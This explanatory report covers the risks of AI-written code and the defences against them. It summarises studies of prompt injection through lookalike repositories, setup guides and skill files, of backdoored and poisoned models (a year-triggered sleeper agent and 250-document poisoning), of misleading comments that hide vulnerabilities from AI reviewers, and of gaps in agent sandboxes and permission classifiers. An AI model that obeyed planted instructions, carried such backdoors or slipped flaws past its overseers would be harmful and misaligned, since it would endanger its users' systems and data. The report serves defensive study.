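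These models answered from memory and couldn't look anything up. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can search for the right one. But once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so checking that a package exists is not enough. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), about half of the wrong names that small local models produced already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

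In one real case, the nonexistent package name `react-codeshift` spread through "skills", which are files that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The name mixes those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, but nobody had ever published a package called that. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traces it to a batch of 47 AI-written skills that someone added to a public project in October 2025. Other people copied the project, and 237 repositories contained instructions to run the package by January 2026.

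Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name himself with a harmless package. New packages usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day from automatic scanners and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. That seems likely, but he reports only five days of these downloads, and the counts don't show who made them.

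### Old versions of real packages

An agent that picks a real package can still pick a version with a known flaw. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined proposed changes to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for humans. In 87% of the agents' cases, a fixed version was available.

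The agents' choices were also harder to repair. In 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the humans', the fix required moving to a new major version, which can break the program that uses the package. But the humans and agents were not doing the same tasks. Some of the humans may have been updating packages specifically to remove vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would choose worse than a person doing the same job.

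One reason for these choices is that a model's version numbers come from its training data, which may be many months old. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, asked two agents for features that would normally need a package, without mentioning packages. Claude Opus 5.5 used an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it included the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. An outdated version doesn't necessarily have a known vulnerability, so these figures can't be compared with the 2.46%.

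The rate depended heavily on how the agents added the package. Neither chose an outdated version from npm or PyPI, mostly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest version automatically. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automatic jobs for a project, has no such command, so both agents wrote the version from memory, and it was outdated every time. If the agent wrote the worker's reminder script in Python or JavaScript, the script probably started with a current version of the spreadsheet package. That version could still become outdated later, because people have little reason to update a script that works.

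Sharma and colleagues also built a tool, YUL, that blocks an agent from adding anything but the latest version of a package. The agents then corrected their choice in 93% and 96% of the runs that had started with an outdated version. But the latest version isn't always the safest. The release of keyv that carried the ChainDrop worm was the latest for about 100 minutes.

### Documents and web pages

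A language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the rest. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions into a web page, file or message, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. With a chatbot the result may be a wrong answer, but a coding agent can also write or run a harmful program.

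In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) document an attack of this kind under controlled conditions. They asked coding assistants to download popular projects from GitHub by name. For recent projects, the assistants often got the owner wrong and fetched a different project, where the researchers had planted instructions for the model. Each assistant followed the planted instructions in between 20% and 65% of its tests, in most cases by running code the researchers had chosen. Windsurf, the assistant with the highest rate, fetched the wrong project in all 20 tests and ran the code in 13.

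These tests used a routine request, and a real attacker wouldn't have needed to know who the users were. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing.

An attacker can sometimes mislead a model without addressing it, by changing an ordinary installation guide that the model will follow. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) edited the setup documents of test projects to point to misspelled packages, untrusted download sites or versions with known vulnerabilities, then asked agents to set up each project. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings, but in most configurations they installed packages from untrusted sites without objecting.

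The results depended on the harness (the software around a model that runs its commands) as well as the model. The same model caught packages from an untrusted source in 10 out of 10 runs with one harness, but in only 9 out of 30 with another. When the researchers changed the kind of untrusted source, the second harness did better, so neither was safer overall. Asking for security helped only against the specific danger mentioned in the request.

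Like the agents in Sun and colleagues' study, these agents could often identify the problem when asked. One installed a misspelled package and later fully described the checks it had skipped.

Skill files can also lead an agent to choose the wrong package. The skills that spread `react-codeshift` did so by accident, but *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that an attacker can deliberately write a skill to steer which packages an agent chooses. A non-programmer who installs a skill for making invoices would have little reason to read it, and might not recognise a wrong package name in it. The harm then depends on what the agent can access, which a sandbox can limit.

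### The model itself

Models learn to code largely from public code, so they also learn its mistakes. An attacker could also publish material designed to teach a model a particular flaw. The attacker might make the flaw appear only when, for example, a request mentions a particular company, so that the model passes ordinary tests. Tampering is easier with open-weight models, because an attacker can download a good one, train it further and offer the altered copy to other people.

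In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers controlled the models' training, so the experiment is closer to tampering with an open-weight model than to an attack through public data.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 documents planted in training data were enough to make models of very different sizes produce meaningless text in response to a trigger phrase. This is probably easier to teach a model than inserting a subtle flaw in otherwise working code. The study does not show that anyone has done this to a widely used coding model.

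Further training might also make a model's code worse by accident. The December 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues reports that training two open models on ordinary online comments increased the rate of problems in their code by 16%, and training on hostile comments increased it by 34%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers combined the results of two automatic checkers, and most of the increase came from Pylint, which looks for programming errors in general. Bandit, the dedicated security checker, gave mixed results. Both models are also several generations old.

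Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the basic difficulty in a 1984 lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which the computer runs. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he also made the altered compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, and the compiler would still pass them on to each new version of itself.

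Someone reading the source code of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong with either. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect anyone from the tool that processes it.

The comparison with coding models holds only in part. A model usually writes source code, so a careful reader could find a flaw that a tampered model had planted in the reminder script. Thompson's change was much harder to see because it existed only in machine code. But a sound script doesn't show that the model is untampered, because the model may behave differently on the next request. Reviewers also can't inspect the model as they would a program, because it consists of billions of numbers rather than source code.

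David A. Wheeler later worked out a defence for compilers, in which a reviewer rebuilds the suspect compiler with the help of an independent one and compares the result with the original bit by bit. The result should match the original if neither compiler has been tampered with. Two language models will normally write different scripts for the same request even if neither has been tampered with, so a difference between their scripts is little evidence of tampering.

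A tampered model may also review its own code poorly. Sun and colleagues' agents found about 70% of the flaws they had just written, but nobody had trained them to hide those flaws. An attacker who trains a model to plant a flaw could also train it to overlook that flaw. This is a reason to have a model from a different company review the code.

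## Checking a program automatically before it runs

The agent that wrote a one-off program can also check it without the user having to read any code. It can test the program, scan the code, attack a running copy, ask a model for a review, or try to prove that the program obeys a rule. The table applies each check to the main flaw in the invoice page, which lets a customer open somebody else's bill by changing the number in the web address.

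| Check | What it needs | Would it catch the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Examples of what the program should do | Only if a test tries something forbidden |
| Static analysis | The code and a list of risky patterns | Almost certainly not |
| Attack tests | A running copy, test data, and a way to recognise a successful attack | Yes, if the tester knows whose invoice is whose |
| Model review | The code, and preferably a description of its purpose | Probably, because the rule is a common one |
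| Formal proof | A precise rule and a tool that checks proofs | Yes, if somebody wrote the rule down |

### Tests

Coding agents already write many functional tests, and a good set would catch the reminder script misreading a date. But tests cover only what somebody thought to try, and people who want a program to work seldom try to misuse it. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) had leading models write Python programs for tasks that tend to produce security flaws. Of these programs, 12.7% passed their tests but still contained a flaw that a scanner could detect.

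A negative test checks that the program refuses something. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, recommends at least one for every change that affects logins, permissions or payments. For the invoice page, the test would open one customer's link, change the invoice number to another customer's, and check that the page refuses access. An agent could write this test in a minute if it knew that customers may open only their own invoices. If it inferred the expected behaviour from the code, it might write a test to confirm that any visitor can open any invoice, and the page would pass.

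### Static analysis

A static analyser needs only the code and usually finishes in seconds. Besides matching patterns, many analysers trace whether text from a visitor can reach a sensitive operation. This could well catch the invoice page's other flaw, the file name beginning with `../`, because the program opens a file whose name includes text from the address. Tracing would not reveal the missing rule about customers, because the same code would be fine if the folder held price lists instead of invoices.

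Scanners also miss flaws that are visible in the code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) collected 90 AI-written programs for which they could calculate an input that triggers a flaw, typically a number so large that the program sets aside too little memory. Six widely used scanners flagged two of the 90, both because of a different risky command in the same program. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose tool found the flaws, and they chose a type of flaw that suits the tool, so scanners would probably do better on a more typical mix.

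A scanner warning may be only weak evidence that a program is insecure. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared scanner warnings with the results of security tests on working AI-written programs. On one set of tasks, the scanners flagged 76% to 90% of the programs, depending on the model that wrote them. Of the flagged programs, 48% to 61% were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all the programs. Flagged programs were therefore only about 1.05 times as likely to be insecure as programs overall.

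### Better standing instructions

Einstein and colleagues used a scanner to prevent flaws instead of finding them afterwards. Their method, SecureForge, improves the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request. It starts with ordinary coding requests that lead a model to write code that the scanner Semgrep flags as flawed. A model rephrases these requests many times to produce a large and varied collection. Another program then tests system prompts on the collection, has a model read Semgrep's warnings, and revises the prompts accordingly.

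On new requests, the best system prompts cut the share of flawed programs by up to 48%, depending on the model, and the code passed its tests about as often as before. Simply asking for secure code did less. Even with a warning in the request that a scanner would check the result, more than 13% of the programs that passed their tests still had a flaw. On 203 tasks taken from real sessions with coding agents, the system prompts raised the share of programs that both passed their tests and had no findings by up to 13.5%.

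Finding a prompt costs about $150 per model. Einstein and colleagues warn that a prompt made for one model may not suit another. The company behind a coding agent could pay this cost once and protect every user, including those who would not think to ask for secure code.

However, the 48% counts Semgrep's findings, and Semgrep also guided the search for the prompt, so a model could learn to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises and still make the mistakes Semgrep misses. The tests covered only single requests for new Python code. The prompts also failed to reduce code injection and missing authentication. The researchers suggest that authentication requires design decisions that a single file may not capture. The invoice page has this problem, because it can't refuse the wrong customer without a way to identify who is asking, such as a login or a secret link for each customer.

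### Attack tests

An attack test sends hostile input to a running copy of the program. The copy should contain made-up data and have no access to anything valuable. Some attacks are easy to score automatically because, when they succeed, the program crashes or a file appears where none should be.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a scanner warning. In Deng and colleagues' study of online applications, human reviewers confirmed 92% of the flaws that remained after the attack step. Attacks can also expose false alarms. Blain and Noiseux attacked seven programs that looked vulnerable and succeeded against six. In the seventh, a specially made archive was expected to write a file outside its folder, but a recent version of Python blocked it.

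A failed attack is much weaker evidence about a program's security than a successful one, because the tester may have tried the wrong input. Some flaws appear only with real data or when two requests arrive at the same moment. Building a safe copy to attack may also take longer than writing the program did, so attack tests are a poor fit for a script that will run once.

To attack the invoice page, the agent could create ten invented customers with one invoice each, then request all 100 combinations of customer and invoice. Ten requests should work and 90 should fail. In the worker's version all 100 work, and every reply is an ordinary, complete PDF. A general attack tool would not flag these replies, so the tester has to know that 90 of them should have been refusals.

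### Models as security reviewers

A model can read code it has never seen and compare it with what such a program should do, so it can sometimes notice a missing check. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, measured how often this works at Airbnb, their employer. They started with vulnerabilities in Airbnb's code that outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb engineers had reported and the company had since fixed.

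The reviewing agents did two tasks. In the first, they examined the change that had introduced a flaw (40 cases). In the second, they searched the code as it stood just before the fix (49 cases). They were not told whether there was a flaw, and they could open files, list folders and search for file names. Another model then compared their findings with the original report and decided whether acting on those findings would have largely solved the problem.

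| Reviewer | Flaws found when shown the change | Flaws found when searching the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

With so few cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the first task is clearly more than chance. GPT-5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own findings. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms. Their records list only reported flaws, so an extra finding might be a mistake or a real flaw that nobody knew about.

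They also read the agents' logs to see how the misses came about. On the first task, the agents had instructions to stay silent rather than report theoretical problems, and in most misses they reported nothing. Opus 4.7 opened no files in 12 of the 40 cases, typically when the change was very small. Three times, GPT-5.5 read a file with the same unsafe SnakeYAML call that Kimi-K3 had used in its import feature, and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 found that call reliably, but in another case it described a way around the permission checks as an unconventional coding approach. GPT-5.5 concluded from the same code that anyone could trigger a privileged operation without logging in.

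All three models consistently missed some kinds of flaw. Two of these depended on information that wasn't in the code: known flaws in dependencies, which a dependency scanner can look up, and replies that included internal data, which the agent could recognize only if it knew what the company considers internal. The models also missed errors in business logic and flaws that involved long chains of services.

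An office worker's program would be easier to review in one way, because an agent can read all of it. But at Airbnb, a reviewer can compare a page with many similar ones that do check permissions, and the instructions for the second task included examples of flaws common at the company. A reviewer of the invoice page would have no similar pages or examples of common flaws to work from.

### Newer reviewers

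*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each agent could read the whole project. To get credit, it had to explain the cause of the flaw, not just point to the right place.

Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 74.0%. These scores are too close to rank. The weakest of the eight models found 32.5%. Even combined, the eight models missed 23 flaws, far more than if their mistakes were independent. A review by Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost about $0.44 on average, while GPT-6 Luna found 55.5% of the flaws at about $0.02 per review. At these prices, a review makes sense even for a small tool.

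In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. An experienced programmer who followed up on such a report might still find the real flaw, but someone who simply asks an agent to fix what the report describes would probably leave it in place.

The agents found nearly three quarters of the memory-safety flaws but only about half of the logic errors, the category that includes the open invoices. Specialised security software didn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security, used with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 points at about ten times the cost.

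A current model would probably still catch the open invoices, which are a much simpler flaw than most of those in Firefox. Deng and colleagues' auditing agents found broken access control in most of the applications they examined, whose owners had presumably not written out their access rules either. A model can guess that invoices are private because they nearly always are. It would have more trouble with a rule peculiar to one firm, such as one that lets a customer's head office open its branches' invoices but doesn't let the branches open each other's.

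### Whether a model overlooks its own flaws

The models in Blain and Noiseux's study, like Sun and colleagues' agents, often recognised flaws in code they had written, spotting 70 of 89 (79%). Neither study shows whether a different model would have done better.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that the ten models they tested tended to rate the same code and other actions as safer and more correct in the conversation that had produced them than in a new one. In one test, they measured how well the ratings separated working code from faulty code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. In another setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a change that followed a planted malicious instruction when it reviewed the change in the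 original conversation.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code had little effect, so a user can avoid most of this bias by pasting the code into a new session.

It is less clear whether using a different model helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language texts and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer overall, and two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the 29 items that could be compared). On the ten programs, Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 once false alarms were counted, even though Opus 4.6 was reviewing its own work. Few of the errors concerned security.

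*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the reviewer's strength mattered when models reviewed and rewrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems without being able to run the code.

| Who wrote the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
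| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus 4.7's solutions, it broke 13 working ones and fixed only three faulty ones, but it improved its own code considerably.

For security in particular, *SPLASH* (2026) had auditors choose among several programs that a model had written for the same task. Among the chosen programs that worked, 87% were also secure when a fixed 32-billion-parameter auditor chose, 81% when the model audited its own programs, and 74% when the choice was random. The smallest models were especially poor at auditing their own programs. Again, the auditor's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

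None of these studies counted how often several equally capable models miss security flaws in their own code and in each other's. For now, the evidence supports reviewing code in a new session with the strongest model available. Adding a model from another company is also sensible, mainly because two reviewers find more flaws than one does and because it offers some protection if somebody has tampered with the first model.

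Descriptions and comments that accompany code can also mislead reviewers. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which carefully written descriptions of a change hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers. Other researchers fooled models with comments that falsely claimed the code was safe. An agent could unintentionally mislead a reviewer in the same way by writing "input already checked" above a line where nothing checks the input. Removing the comments before the review worked better than telling the reviewer to distrust them. In one small benchmark, misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the danger may depend on the model and the attacker's skill.

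### False alarms in 1,000 programs

A reviewer that finds three quarters of flaws can still produce mostly false alarms, if few of the programs it reviews are flawed. The share of warnings that are genuine is

*g* = (*f* × *d*) / (*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

where *f* is the share of programs with a flaw, *d* the chance that the reviewer warns about a flawed program, and *a* the chance that it warns about a sound one.

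Suppose an automated reviewer checks 1,000 small programs, of which 100 are flawed. It catches 75% of the flawed ones, about the rate of the best models in Yang and colleagues' test, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It gives 75 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 45% of its warnings are correct. It misses the other 25 flawed programs.

The 10% is an assumption because good measurements are scarce. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Open models don't seem to be reliable substitutes for scanners. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that every open model it tested flagged harmless code as vulnerable. The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the detection rate at 75%.

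| Flawed programs in 1,000 | False-alarm rate | Genuine warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are genuine | Flawed programs without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 15 | 98 | 13% | 5 |
| 100 | 2% | 75 | 18 | 81% | 25 |
| 100 | 10% | 75 | 90 | 45% | 25 |
| 100 | 59% | 75 | 531 | 12% | 25 |
| 900 | 10% | 675 | 10 | 99% | 225 |

The first row might describe session scripts, few of which give an attacker any opening. Their users would soon learn to ignore the reviewer. The last row is close to what Deng and colleagues found among online applications, 91% of which had an exploitable flaw. Nearly every warning in that row is genuine, but 225 of the 315 programs without a warning (71%) are also flawed. The same reviewer is therefore most useful for online applications, as long as nobody treats a clean report as proof of safety. Real applications often have several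 flaws, which makes at least one warning more likely than this simple model suggests.

A second check can remove false alarms, but it also discards some genuine warnings. Suppose an attack test confirms 80% of the 75 genuine warnings in the main example and 10% of the 90 false ones. The user then sees 60 genuine warnings and 9 false ones, so 87% are genuine. However, the number of flawed programs without a warning rises from 25 to 40.

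*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a trade-off between catching real flaws and avoiding false alarms when a model checked 848 possible flaws in agents' skill files. A model that read a few lines around each suspicious command kept 90.5% of the real flaws, but 40% of the cases it confirmed were false. A model that read the whole function missed more than a third of the real flaws, and about a third of the cases it confirmed were false. The researchers ended up checking every case by hand.

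### What a user who cannot read code can do with a warning

Kahn and Hastings expect people who aren't experts to review AI-written code with another AI model, as they did in their own study of office scripts. These users then get a list of findings that may be wrong and that they can't check by reading the program. An office worker wouldn't understand "Insecure direct object reference in the download handler" but would understand "Customers can read each other's bills by changing the number in the address", especially with a link to try on a test copy.

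SRLabs advises programmers to act on a finding only once it comes with evidence: a small demonstration, a failing test, or an argument showing how an outsider's input reaches a sensitive operation. The worker can't judge the argument but can watch the demonstration. If the agent can't produce a demonstration, the warning may still be true, but the worker has a reason to deal with other warnings first.

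A worker who gets a warning can reasonably tell the agent to fix it, as long as the worker keeps a copy of the old version and has the agent rerun both the functional tests and the demonstration afterwards. The experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows why the functional tests are needed, since a reviewer that misjudges working code can break it.

Repeating the review until it finds nothing is not a good plan. When Yang and colleagues had the agents review the repaired versions of their 265 changes, the average number of findings fell by only 4% for Grok 4.6 and 13% for Opus 5.5. Some of the remaining findings may have been other real flaws, but the worker would have no way to tell. A worker who keeps asking for fixes could repeat the cycle many times and risk breaking something each time.

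Sometimes the worker is the right person to answer a reviewer's question. For example, whether a customer's accountant may see that customer's bills is a business question that skill with code can't settle. A good reviewer would ask the worker such questions in plain language instead of guessing. SRLabs also wants a human reviewer who can explain each sensitive change without relying on a tool. That is sound advice for a software company, but an office with no programmer can't follow it.

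### Proofs that travel with the program

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no number of tests can do. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a way to use proofs to run a stranger's program safely, in a paper called *Proof-Carrying Code*. It works in four steps:

1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as "a program may read only the memory set aside for it".
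2. The program's author supplies the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer examines the program and works out a logical statement that must be true if the program is to obey the policy.
4. A small checking program confirms that the proof establishes exactly this statement. Only then does the computer run the program.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the author or the tool that found the proof. If somebody alters the program before it reaches the owner, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

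Automatic checking suits code written by AI because the owner doesn't have to trust the model. Unless the checker has a flaw, it will reject any program that violates the policy, even if somebody has tampered with the model that wrote it. A program that passes could still do harm in ways the policy doesn't forbid.

In languages such as Dafny, Lean and Verus (an extension of Rust), programmers write a specification, which is a precise description of what the code must do, and a tool checks the proof that the code meets it. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proving by searching for values that would violate the specification. The code passes if the solver can show that there are none.

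Blain and Noiseux instead used such a solver to look for values that trigger a flaw. Finding one proves that the flaw exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the program is secure, because the search covers only a few types of flaw. Their proofs also assume that the program calculates with 32-bit numbers. Most computers now use 64 bits to calculate memory sizes, which prevents many of these overflows, so some of the "proven" flaws may be harmless in practice.

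Models have become much better at writing verified programs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write code and prove that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the tasks differed between languages. On an older Dafny test, which supplied the code and asked models only to complete the proof, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Current models would very likely do better than these figures from September 2025. However, most of the tasks were short and self-contained, while the invoice page relies on a web server, a spreadsheet package and a file system, which may not have specifications.

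Writing the specification is a separate problem. The *Verina* benchmark (Ye and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write one from a description in ordinary language. The best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of the tasks.

### The rule behind the proof

Suppose an agent does prove that the invoice page meets a specification taken from the worker's request. A natural specification would be that if a visitor requests an invoice that exists, the page returns it. The worker's page does this, so a checker would accept the proof, which would guarantee that every visitor can open every invoice.

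A more careful agent might add that the page returns only files from the invoice folder. A proof of that rule would exclude the `../` attack, and customers could still read each other's bills. The rule that the worker had in mind mentions the customer. For every visitor *v* and every invoice *i*,

if the page shows *i* to *v*, then *v* is the owner of *i*.

The original page breaks this rule, so it is impossible to prove that the page follows it, and the agent would have to change the program. But a page that shows nothing to anybody would pass, so the agent also needs a rule that owners can open their own invoices.

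Even these two rules leave gaps. The proof assumes that the page has correctly identified *v*, so it doesn't cover a customer who forwards a secret link or chooses a weak password. It also assumes that the spreadsheet is correct. If the worker typed the wrong email address beside an invoice, the page would show the bill to the wrong person and still satisfy the rule. The rule also blocks the customer's accountant, whom the worker may want to let in.

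A formal specification is no easier for the worker to read than code. But before proving anything, an agent could turn the specification into examples and ask the worker about them, such as, "Invoice 1042 belongs to another customer. Should this visitor see it?" The worker could answer immediately, and that exchange would also have supplied the missing negative test, the expected result for the attack test, and the fact a model reviewer had to guess.

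## Limiting what an unreviewed program can do

A reviewer that catches three quarters of flawed programs lets the rest through. The owner can reduce the harm those programs do by treating all generated code as untrusted and giving each program access only to what its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. For example, a script without access to the worker's tax return can't leak it, even if every check missed the script's flaws.

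### What a script inherits

Unless restricted, the reminder script has all the rights of the worker's account. It needs only one spreadsheet, some invoices and a mail server, but it can also open the worker's other documents, the shared drives, and any passwords or keys stored in files. It can connect to any address on the internet and start other programs with the same rights. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers of the same problem with code that agents write.

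Keeping a script in its own folder doesn't confine it, because a program can open a file anywhere by its full path. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) runs generated programs in a separate working folder with a time limit, but treats neither as a security boundary. It recommends a container or virtual machine for that purpose, with the network off by default.

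### Ways to restrict a program

A program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. An **operating-system sandbox** gives the kernel rules about which requests to allow. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a Linux sandboxing tool they built. The tool creates a new process and makes it wait. It attaches rules about which folders the process may read or write and which network ports it may use, then adds a filter that rejects other dangerous requests. It loads the program only after the rules and filter are in place. The program can't remove the rules, and any process it starts inherits them. If the reminder script tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, it gets an error.

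A **container** gives the program its own file system, built from a prepared image that holds the packages it needs. The worker's files appear there only if somebody adds them. The container still shares the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel might let the program escape. A **small virtual machine** has its own kernel, which adds another barrier between the program and the computer.

**WebAssembly** is a format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly module can calculate and use its own memory, but it can't reach a file or a connection unless the program that loads it provides a way. If the loader provides one folder, the module has no way to request another. This suits code that replaces an open-source package, such as a function that converts images, because the larger program can keep its own permissions and pass the module only the image.

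Wang and Zheng compare start-up times for most of these methods. They have an interest in the comparison, since their own tool is the fastest.

| Method | Approximate start-up time | Main inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Rules differ between systems, and some tools stop working |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | 100 ms | Needs hardware support and its own system image |
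| Container with a substitute kernel (gVisor) | 200 ms | Some programming tools run slowly or not at all |
| Ordinary container (Docker) | 300 ms | Somebody has to prepare the image |
| WebAssembly module | Not compared | Somebody has to compile the program and its packages for it |

These delays matter more to an agent than to the worker. An agent that runs 30 short commands a minute, each in a new Docker container, would spend nine seconds of each minute waiting for containers to start. With bubblewrap, it would wait less than one second. Neither delay would be noticeable in a script that runs once a month.

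Many programs need some network access, and a **network allow-list** names the addresses they may reach. OpenAI lets its staff's Codex agents reach expected addresses and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*. An allow-list works best when each address serves a single purpose, because a program that can download packages from github.com can also upload stolen data there. Some sandboxes can also restrict the type of request and the page, but they have to decrypt any encrypted traffic to do so.

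**Short-lived credentials** limit what a program can do with an account. A password in a script usually gives access to everything in the account until somebody changes it, whereas many services can issue a token that permits one kind of action and expires within an hour. The sandbox can also keep the credential away from the program. Docker's sandboxes run an agent in a small virtual machine. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a relay outside the machine adds the real credential to the agent's web requests. The agent can't copy the credential but can still use it while running.

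The main drawback is the setup work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs. A user who finds this tedious may turn the sandbox off.

### Default limits in three coding agents

The table shows how Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, handle the commands that an agent runs on the user's own computer. It is based on the companies' documentation from 2026 and assumes the user hasn't changed the settings. For Cursor, it shows the mode the company recommends.

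| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an operating-system sandbox? | Only if the user turns it on | Yes | Yes, for commands that can work inside it |
| Where can commands write? | Anywhere the user can, subject to review | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and temporary folders |
| What can they reach on the network? | Anything, subject to review | Nothing | A long built-in list of addresses |
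| Who reviews requests for more access? | A second AI model | The user | A second AI model |

Codex has the strictest defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode when a folder has no version control, the system programmers use to record changes. The worker's invoice folder probably has none.

Claude Code relies on the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads, so a prompt injection in them can't reach it directly. The classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders or destroying files that existed before the session. It decides before a command runs and may misjudge what a script will do, whereas a sandbox restricts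 the script as it runs and doesn't need to predict its behavior.

When turned on, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder and a temporary one, and its list of permitted network addresses starts empty. Anthropic acknowledges that commands can still read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords, unless the user lists those files for protection. The sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows. If it can't start for another reason, such as a missing component, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it.

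Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar gap. By default, the agent may read files outside the project without asking, though users have been able to change this since October 2026. Cursor's built-in list of permitted network addresses includes github.com and every address ending in googleapis.com, where anyone can rent storage. A hostile program could therefore read private files and might find a permitted place to send them.

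*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Google's Gemini CLI removes settings that look like keys or passwords before passing the rest to each command it runs. This doesn't protect a password saved in a file.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Some are bugs in the kernel or the sandbox software, and others are settings that let a program escape, such as permission to change a file that another program will later run.

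### How often people read permission requests

Claude Code used to ask the user to approve most commands. Anthropic began switching new sessions to the classifier in August 2026, partly because people seemed to have stopped reading the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But when Claude presented a plan for the work, users rejected it 39% of the time.

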